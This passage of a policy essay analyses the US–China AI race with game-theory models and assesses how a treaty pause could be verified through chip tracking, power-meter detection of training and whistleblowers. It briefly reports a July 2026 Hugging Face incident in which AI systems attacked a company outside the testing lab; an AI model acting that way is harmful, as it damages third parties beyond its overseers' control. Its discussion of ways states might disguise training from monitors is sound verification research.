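Bessent's wording was also loose. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version would allow AI to act autonomously in smaller actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

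Reports that the leaders went further are poorly supported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the Chinese account mentions no such agreement. KJZZ reported that the "joint guardrails" Trump announced the next day have yet to be drawn up, so the two leaders have at most agreed to set guardrails later. BigGo Finance also said that the two sides had agreed to extend their trade truce, whereas Reuters reported that the truce's fate would probably depend on the G20 meeting in December.

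### Promises the parties would keep anyway

MacCarthy and Schonander say that in 2024 the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce their policy on nuclear weapons, not the policy itself. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this a good model for the new dialogue, which they want to limit to exchanges of technical advice. They think red lines might come later, once the two sides have built some trust.

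But this is also a serious objection to starting with red lines, because a joint promise prevents nothing if each state would restrain itself whatever the other did. A list of such promises could grow every year while the race continued in everything that mattered, and leaders could point to the list as proof of progress.

One reply is that a government may not know what the other wants. Suppose A's generals propose to automate launch decisions only because they expect B to automate its own and gain a few minutes in a crisis. That is an assurance game. In the earlier example, A held back if it thought B was more than 50% likely to do the same, so a statement that raised A's estimate from 40% to 60% would change its choice. But A should not be too easily convinced, because B would want A to hold back even if B planned to automate.

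Another reply is that the statement gives both sides a reference point. Negotiators who have already accepted "human control" can argue about what it requires, and officials who oppose a new weapon can quote their own president. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Xi, Trump and Putin reaffirmed those words in Shenzhen 41 years later and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But to dismantle missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union needed a separate treaty in 1987, with inspectors on both sides.

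Something similar may be happening with AI. The Global Call cites the 2024 statement as a principle the two countries have already accepted, and Bessent's version extends human control from nuclear weapons to other military action. But nobody has shown that the Shenzhen understanding grew out of the 2024 statement, which a different American president made.

Supporters of red lines also hope that keeping easy promises will build trust for harder ones, but a kept promise builds more trust when it was tempting to break. Suppose government A thinks government B is equally likely to be reliable or to cheat whenever it would benefit. A reliable B keeps a promise 95% of the time. If the promise is very easy to keep, an unreliable B might keep it 90% of the time, so seeing B comply raises A's confidence that B is reliable only from 50% to 51%. If an unreliable B would keep a harder promise only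 half the time, seeing B comply raises A's confidence to 66%. These figures assume that A can see whether B complied, which it probably could not with a promise about nuclear command. The two governments would therefore learn more about each other if the first list included something they were tempted to do and could observe each other doing, though they would also take longer to agree on it.

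## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

A government is tempted to break a promise of restraint if T, its payoff from racing alone, is greater than C, its payoff from mutual restraint. The earlier tables used invented payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, derives them from the value of being first, the value of being second, the advantage that racing gives and the danger it creates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depending on the size of these four quantities.

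### Where the payoffs come from

In the model, two equally placed states are trying to build AGI, and one will get there first. The winner receives a benefit worth A, and the other receives a benefit worth B from using the technology once it spreads. Each state chooses once whether to proceed cautiously or to race, which takes resources away from safety. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious state wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Racing by either state also does harm c to both, because it makes uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war between great powers more likely.

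The four payoffs are then:

- C = (A + B)/2
- R = (A + B)/2 − c
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting C from T shows that a state does better by racing against a cautious rival when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the gain from racing, which is the improvement in a state's chance of being first multiplied by the extra value of being first. The right side is the danger the state brings on itself. If the rival is already racing, both states bear the harm c whether or not the first one races, so racing is always the best reply.

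Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Racing alone raises a state's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. Which game the states are playing depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 2.

| Shared cost c | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Assurance game |

Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a comparison between the rewards of being first and the risks of haste. The condition for restraint in their formula is easier to meet than that summary suggests, because the danger can be smaller than the prize. In the example, c only has to exceed a quarter of the difference between A and B, or half of it even if a lone racer were certain to win.

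The model assumes that two racing states are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would change the game. Suppose a second racer adds a further cost of 3 to both states. With c at 1, R falls from 5 to 2, which is below S, and the states are playing Chicken. With c at 3, R falls to 0, and each state does best to restrain itself whatever the other does. So if a two-sided race is much more dangerous than a one-sided one, racing may not be the only sensible response to a rival that races.

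### How sure a state has to be

Putting these payoffs into the earlier formula for the confidence a state needs in an assurance game gives

p > (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

When c is 3, the threshold is two thirds. A state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain itself expects 4.2 from racing and 4 from restraint, so it races. The threshold falls to a half if c is 4 and to a fifth if c is 10. If c is below 2, the threshold is above 1, so a state races even if it is certain its rival will restrain itself.

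Agreeing about the danger is therefore not enough to make two governments hold back. They may not even realise that they agree. Suppose both put c at 3, but each sees an even chance that the other puts it at only 1 and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 50% sure of the other's restraint, so both race. This is why Abraham and colleagues want each government to know the other's view of the danger as well as its conduct. (They also have a repeated version of the model, in which states can punish a racer.)

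A visible first move would help. If one state restrains itself and its rival sees this before choosing, a rival that puts c at 3 will follow, because it prefers 6 to 5. If the first state races, the rival will too. Let q be the chance that the rival sees the danger as the first state does. Going first with restraint has an expected payoff of 6q + 1(1 − q), and racing has a payoff of 3, so restraint is better if q is above two fifths, which is well below two thirds. But the rival has to be able to observe the restraint, and the first state bears all the risk of being wrong.

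### Why close rivals cut corners

Real governments and companies can give up safety a little at a time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that each have a level of capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

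Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could overtake it with safety just under 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to the laggard, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.5, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile. The laggard would then have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it can expect from losing. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to about 0.17 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 83%.

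Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum; the higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
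| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest, but it is hardly a practical policy because a developer that has trained a model can compare it with others. The realistic choice is between secrecy, where each team knows only its own capability and cuts corners when it is weak, and openness, where each team knows everyone's capability and cuts corners when a rival is close. Openness is safer than secrecy in the second row, where enmity is lower, but more dangerous in the third.

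In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states again trade safety against performance, but a performance lead only improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 2, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20.

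More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves the odds of winning more. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, between fairly hostile states, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness passes 6.

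Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid how many missiles it had while boasting about them. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the space race. These cases were chosen as illustrations, and they fit the model only loosely. The missile build-up mostly involved producing more weapons, and the space race endangered astronauts more than it endangered the world.

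The atomic bomb is a better example of a race becoming more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government was much surer of what it had to do, and it spent money to speed up the work. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But rivalry does not explain everything, since the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

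Decisiveness also affects which game states are playing in the RAND model, because it determines x. Suppose racing improves a state's performance by 0.2, with A at 10, B at 2 and c at 1. If decisiveness is 2, a cautious state wins about 40% of the time against a racing one, and the gain from racing is about 0.8. The states are then in an assurance game, although each has to be 79% sure that the other will be cautious. If decisiveness is 6, the cautious state wins only 23% of the time, the gain is about 2.1, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An assurance game could therefore become a prisoner's dilemma as AGI gets closer and developers become surer of how to build it, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

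### Does parity help?

Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues calculate how dangerous a race is if nobody stops it. They do not study agreements, so their results don't show that closely matched rivals are the least likely to agree. A more dangerous race also gives both sides a stronger reason to avoid it.

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study an agreement in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research in return. They find that when technological leadership is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind has little to threaten the leader with, so the leader need not offer it much. A laggard that is nearly level may prefer to try to win.

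Hostility between rivals also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap between leader and laggard raises the danger between bitter enemies but lowers it between milder rivals. An enemy that is far behind and dreads losing may gamble on an unsafe system, while a milder rival would let the leader go ahead.

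Parity can help get states to negotiate, because neither can ignore the other and neither has to accept permanent second place. But it makes things worse if the talks fail and the race is decisive. It could also make an agreement harder to keep, since closely matched rivals may have less time to respond to a breakout when a small advance is enough to put one ahead. The best time for a deal may be when the laggard is close enough to be taken seriously but too far behind to win with one quick burst of cheating. Nobody has measured where that point lies for the United States and China.

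### How much is coming first worth?

Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Such a figure is of little help in determining whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because the gain from racing depends only on the difference between A and B. Adding the same amount to A and B makes both states richer without changing that difference.

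Large benefits can even favour restraint. Suppose that racing by either state carries a risk of losing everything instead of the fixed cost c. With A at 10 and B at 2, a lone racer gets 8 if nothing goes wrong, compared with 6 from mutual restraint, so racing is the better choice if the risk is below 25%. With A at 20 and B at 12, the figures are 18 and 16, and racing is the better choice only if the risk is below about 11%.

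The answer therefore depends on how much more the leader gets and for how long. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that a follower could narrow the gap in models quickly and cheaply, but the evidence on chips suggests a longer-lasting lead. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the most advanced Nvidia chips it could buy under licence while it tried to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind", Reuters reported. He was defending export controls, so he had reason to emphasise China's difficulties. Still, a lead could be brief in models and long in chips, because a company can copy a model but lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of people.

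The value of second place depends on such uses. Abraham and colleagues note that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the best models. If China could get most of the benefits that way, B would be close to A and China would gain little by racing. A follower can also learn from the leader's mistakes, which in some industries makes it better to be second. If that were true of AI, there would be no reason to race.

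Earlier technology races mostly produced short leads. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, and the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb the year after the first American test. Neither leader used its head start to disarm its rival. These cases don't disprove the view that superintelligence, unlike any earlier technology, would give its owner a permanent advantage within weeks. The evidence supports a modest difference between A and B for the AI that companies sell now, but for superintelligence the difference could be anything up to the value of national survival.

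The same belief tends to raise c because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a system that powerful could also threaten its owner. If A − B and c both grow tenfold, the game does not change. So the claim that superintelligence would be enormously powerful does not by itself favor racing or restraint. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the power or the danger grows faster.

### Have the incidents of 2026 changed what leaders say?

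In the model, leaders' choices depend on how much danger they perceive. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might have increased that perceived danger by showing that AI systems could attack a company outside the laboratory that was testing them.

Xi's emphasis differed between July and November. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Those remarks were about who benefits from AI. His appeal to Trump in November, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, was about security and human control. The difference may reflect the audience, since he was speaking to a conference about development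 in July and to a rival president in November.

The United States and China announced their September dialogue in nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks before the announcement. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

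He sounded much the same in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a speech rejecting global regulation, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. If he meant this, he puts c above zero but not very high. His remark the next day about AI being "too super" suggests a higher value, though it may only reflect a different mood.

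Press accounts of these statements do not link them to the incidents. Public pressure or the several scheduled summits could have contributed as much to the dialogue as what happened at Hugging Face.

Some warnings about the danger of AI are also arguments for racing. According to Reuters, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The danger he described comes from what the rival might do with AI. In the model, that danger lowers the value of being second, which increases the gain from racing. A government can therefore become much more afraid of AI and less willing to restrain itself.

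Only the fear that the United States and China share favours a treaty, and there is little public evidence that it has grown. American statements fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in which Washington doesn't trust Beijing. Chinese statements fit an assurance game better, but a country that is behind has reason to call for cooperation in either game.

### Firms and unequal states

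The RAND model assumes that governments set the pace and companies follow, but in the United States, at least, companies also race each other. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff in 2025 to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI. A company may count less of the danger than its government does, because it would not bear most of the damage. Suppose the government estimates c at 3, and a company with the same prospects expects to bear only a third of that. The government is then in an assurance game with China, while its companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. The government can solve the companies' problem by law, but nobody can do the same for governments. The government also has to be willing to pass such a law, and a treaty that Washington would prefer to keep could still fail if it left American firms free to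 follow their own incentives.

The model also gives the two states equal chances. Suppose instead that the leader would win 80% of the time if both states chose the same pace, 90% if it raced alone and 55% if only the laggard raced. With A at 10, B at 2 and c at 1, the leader gains 0.8 by racing against a cautious laggard, which is less than the cost. The laggard gains 2 by racing against a cautious leader, which is more than the cost. The leader would therefore keep an agreement that the laggard would break, but the leader can foresee this, so both race. This supports part of the sceptics' suspicion of China, though only if China is behind and puts c below 2. It also suggests that a treaty should make second place worth more to the laggard. If second place were worth 7 to China instead of 2, China would gain only 0.75 by racing alone and would prefer mutual restraint too.

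Governments may also disagree about how great the danger is. If Washington puts c at 1 and Beijing puts it at 3, both race, as in the earlier example of two states with different preferences. Beijing would gain more from convincing American officials that the danger is real than from repeating that it is willing to cooperate.

### What evidence could settle it

Better measurements could narrow the argument about x. Developers know how long their safety work takes, and outsiders can see how long competitors take to match a new model. If thorough testing delays a release by one month and leads usually last six months, a cautious leader normally stays ahead and would gain little by racing. If leads last three weeks, the same delay could let a competitor overtake the leader.

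The difference between A and B is harder to measure, but the time followers take to catch up gives a first indication. It would be more informative to know whether they also catch up in military use, and whether a chip shortage stops them from running what they have copied. If they are slow to catch up in either respect, a prisoner's dilemma is more likely.

The relevant evidence for c is evidence of the danger that haste adds. An accident that would also have happened at a cautious pace is a reason to worry about AI, but it does not make racing worse than restraint. Investigators of an incident like the one at Hugging Face could therefore ask whether the developer had skipped or shortened a precaution, and whether a few more weeks would have prevented the attack. Several accidents traced to haste would be stronger evidence for an assurance game than many more accidents with other causes.

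A government's preferences cannot be observed directly, but a state could test a rival's by pausing some visible activity for a fixed time and publicly promising to resume if the rival did not do the same. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would normally press ahead, while one in an assurance game would have reason to follow. A single matching pause would prove little, because the rival might hold back briefly in the hope of winning a larger concession. A government's attitude to inspection would be better evidence. A government that most prefers mutual restraint benefits from letting foreigners confirm its compliance, because that gives them the confidence to hold back too. One that means to cheat wants inspectors only in the other country. But an honest government may also resist inspection to protect military and commercial secrets.

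## Can cheating be detected in time?

A government tempted to cheat has to weigh the value of a secret lead against the chance that the other side will find out in time to respond. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as they catch enough of them early enough that the risk outweighs the gain.

### How good the inspections have to be

Suppose state A secretly races while state B keeps to the agreement, and let d be the chance that B discovers this within the response window. If B does, it starts racing too, and A gets R. If B finds out too late or never, A gets T. Cheating is then worth dR + (1 − d)T to A on average, while compliance is worth C, so A prefers to comply when

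d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is what A gains by cheating if B misses it. The denominator is the difference between A's payoff from getting away with it and from getting caught. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threshold is one half, or seven eighths if success would bring dominance, the same as for sabotage.

In an assurance game, neither state is tempted to cheat on a partner that complies, but inspections can still reassure them. In the earlier example where falling behind was disastrous (S = −7), a state had to be 90% sure of the other's restraint before it would hold back. If each state had a 50% chance of discovering the other's breakout in time, it would need to be only 75% sure. A government that thought the other side 80% likely to comply would then hold back instead of racing.

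### Why a pause gets harder to police

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University applies this condition to a pause in AI development. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research, and either could secretly resume AI development.

The payoffs combine the value of surviving with the value of controlling powerful AI. Survival is worth 1 to each government and full control another 4. Each can expect half of that control if both pause or both race, while a successful cheat takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. This gives

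- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

The chance of timely detection therefore has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At that threshold, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The treaty protects the complying state only because its rival has made the same calculation and decided not to try. If the rival values control more than anyone assumed, it may try, and it will probably succeed.

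In Gan's model, once a state starts cheating, discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires a rate of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Better monitoring costs more, and Gan sets the cost to each state at 27m, which is 0.86 here. Each state gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, so both are willing to pay for this monitoring.

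But neither state will pay more than 1.5, which limits how good the inspections can be. If the states spent the whole gain on monitoring, they would have a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. A 90% chance would cost each of them about 5.2. On these assumptions, two governments can afford enough monitoring to deter each other from cheating, though it would give them no better than an even chance of catching a breakout in time.

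The window is 12 months at the start because the follower needs that long to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This is twice its original lag, because much of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the model, the follower starts with a gap of G, closes it by a fixed amount a each month through its own research, and closes a further fraction δ of whatever remains by copying. It catches up in

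ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. If copying closes 13% of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, this comes to 12 months. If the follower's own research doubles in speed, it comes to about 8.

Cheating becomes harder to detect in time as a pause goes on, because both states keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause has as much research to do as one that starts on the first day, but it has 16 times the compute. The leader therefore has less time to notice, and the two states have to buy more monitoring to keep the chance of detection at 32%.

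| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, and until month 18.9 both states do better than that by continuing the pause and paying for enough monitoring. After that, the window for detecting cheating is shorter than 6.89 months, and the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them, even though the leader's lead has not changed since the first day.

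Gan also calculates how changes in the terms or circumstances would move that date.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both states do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
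| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. In the example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which raises C to about 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The benefit disappears if having to check the safety research too raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring is close to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers, when a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

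In the last row, a follower six months behind with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months. Rivals this closely matched therefore could not start a pause at Gan's baseline cost, but they could at half that cost.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan's paper is a preprint by a single author, who used the AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra. The paper's payoffs are assumptions, so month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and takes the main features of the scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose own Plan A envisages a five-year pause.

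Another important assumption in the model is that a leader has lost once the follower overtakes it. But in Gan's scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken is therefore a real loss only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

The payoffs are also based on a 40% chance of catastrophe from a race that begins at the start of the pause, whereas the chance in the scenario is 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the leader to join, and cooperation could then be sustained until month 10.4.

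The model also assumes there are no false alarms. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is cheating. B's monitors would catch a breakout 32% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 5% of the time if A were complying. After an alarm, the chance that A is cheating is only about 25%. If B resumed racing after every alarm, it would usually be abandoning a partner that was complying.

The more durable result is that the response window shrinks while the visible gap stays the same, as long as a cheat can draw on a growing stock of chips. Negotiators could therefore plan for inspections that become stricter over time, or limit the growth in chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes caps on chip production.

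### What inspectors could use

Gan's model represents monitoring with a single variable, but real inspectors would combine many methods, which differ in what they can detect and how soon they could be used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared six groups of methods that states could use side by side. The table draws mainly on these two assessments.

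| Method | What it could catch | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and tracking of new chips | Chips diverted to secret sites | Usable soon |
| Visits to declared data centres | Missing or undeclared chips at those sites | Usable now, but takes many inspectors |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now for the largest sites |
| Power meters and devices that record network traffic | Forbidden training disguised as permitted work | Under development |
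| Repeating samples of declared work | False accounts of what the chips did | Needs research and computers that both sides trust |
| Security features built into chips | Forbidden work on those chips | Partly in use commercially; years from being secure against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Intelligence agencies | Any violation | In use, with uncertain results |

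Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty were the least mature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that the great majority of methods needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because inspectors with enough access to a building can often do without the missing technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then, which is discouraging for the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

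### Counting chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print the chips. Inspectors at these factories could record every new AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. If a factory refused inspection, the other parties could at least see that the factory existed.

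Keeping track of a chip afterwards is harder. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. However, a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

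Simpler checks are also available. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established. It also proposes a newer method, asking owners at short notice to return particular chips. The proposals are for American export controls, which could serve as a trial for a treaty.

Old chips are a bigger problem than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips like those in the earlier example could complete the large training run described there, which used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in ten days. A single owner is unlikely to hold all the missing chips, but a government joining a treaty would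 want to confirm that.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well an outsider could find a hidden data centre from its cooling equipment and power use. They measured a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The times below assume the same performance per chip as the earlier example.

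| Hidden chips | What might give the site away | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Enormous cooling plant and power supply | 7 hours | 100 days |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 3 days | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 28 years |
| 100 | Very little; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | About 280 years |

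The evidence that satellites can detect data centres comes from one open study. Its method found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four that used less. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the operators of these sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately conceals them.

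Whether small sites matter depends on the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site that satellites would probably miss could exceed that within a month, though it would take decades to complete the larger run. But better algorithms would make small sites more dangerous. If the necessary compute fell to a third in a year, 10,000 chips could then match today's larger run in 11 months instead of 2.8 years.

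A state could also link many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might carry out one large training run together. Harack and colleagues assume developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so they would apply verification to small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

Chip tracking could also slow the shrinking of the response window in Gan's model. In the model, a cheater can use its usual share of its country's growing stock of chips until someone catches it. If inspectors tracked every new chip and restricted declared chips to permitted work, a cheater would have only the chips it had hidden when the treaty began. The window would then shrink mainly because of better algorithms.

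### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre could have exactly the chips it declared and still train a forbidden model while claiming to serve customers. Inspectors would need to distinguish training from serving customers without reading the company's code.

One clue is the rhythm of electricity use. During training, thousands of chips usually repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm even when an operator hides it among permitted work. After a day, the strongest disguise the researchers found still escaped detection in about one run in seven. It also needed 93% more compute to train the model equally well, so a run that would have taken 100 days would take 193, giving the other side more time even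 if the disguise succeeded.

This is a much better chance of detection than the 32% in Gan's example, but it applies only where inspectors have installed a meter. Older classifiers also looked accurate. Ansari reports that they recognised AI training 95% of the time when data centres cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested them against operators trying to fool them.

Inspectors could also audit how a site uses its chips. The operator would list what its chips did in every hour, and inspectors would check the list. The operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation. The margin of error has to be small. If inspectors could not account for 1% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the missing hours would equal 1,000 chips running full-time, enough to exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in 29 days.

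To check the list, inspectors could repeat parts of the declared work. A developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors would take one copy, run the declared data and code for the next stretch, and check whether the result matched the next copy. This would expose an operator who had made up the declared work to hide something else. But the repeated runs need a computer that neither side can tamper with, which Baker and colleagues list among the things that still have to be built.

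Chips could in principle keep the records themselves. The H100 can already prove what software it is running, but only for work on one chip at a time, whereas frontier training uses thousands. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Buyers would also have to trust the maker. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American chip's meter had no other function.

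Some researchers think separate devices attached to the network could perhaps be ready within months, because they can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching only the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would have one connection to guard instead of thousands.

### People who might talk

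Large secret projects have to employ people, any of whom might reveal them. Suppose each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. If 200 people know, there is an 87% chance that at least one will reveal it that year. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%. About 39 people would have to know for the chance to reach the 32% in Gan's example.

The calculation overstates inspectors' chances, because a government would choose loyal people for such a project and threaten those who talked. Baker and colleagues give the same reason for doubting how well whistleblower programmes would work. But such programmes need no new technology, and an interview can expose a false account of what a data centre is for. Outsiders sometimes expose cheating too. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, according to *Governing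 dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Inspectors then went in and confirmed that Iran had violated its obligations.

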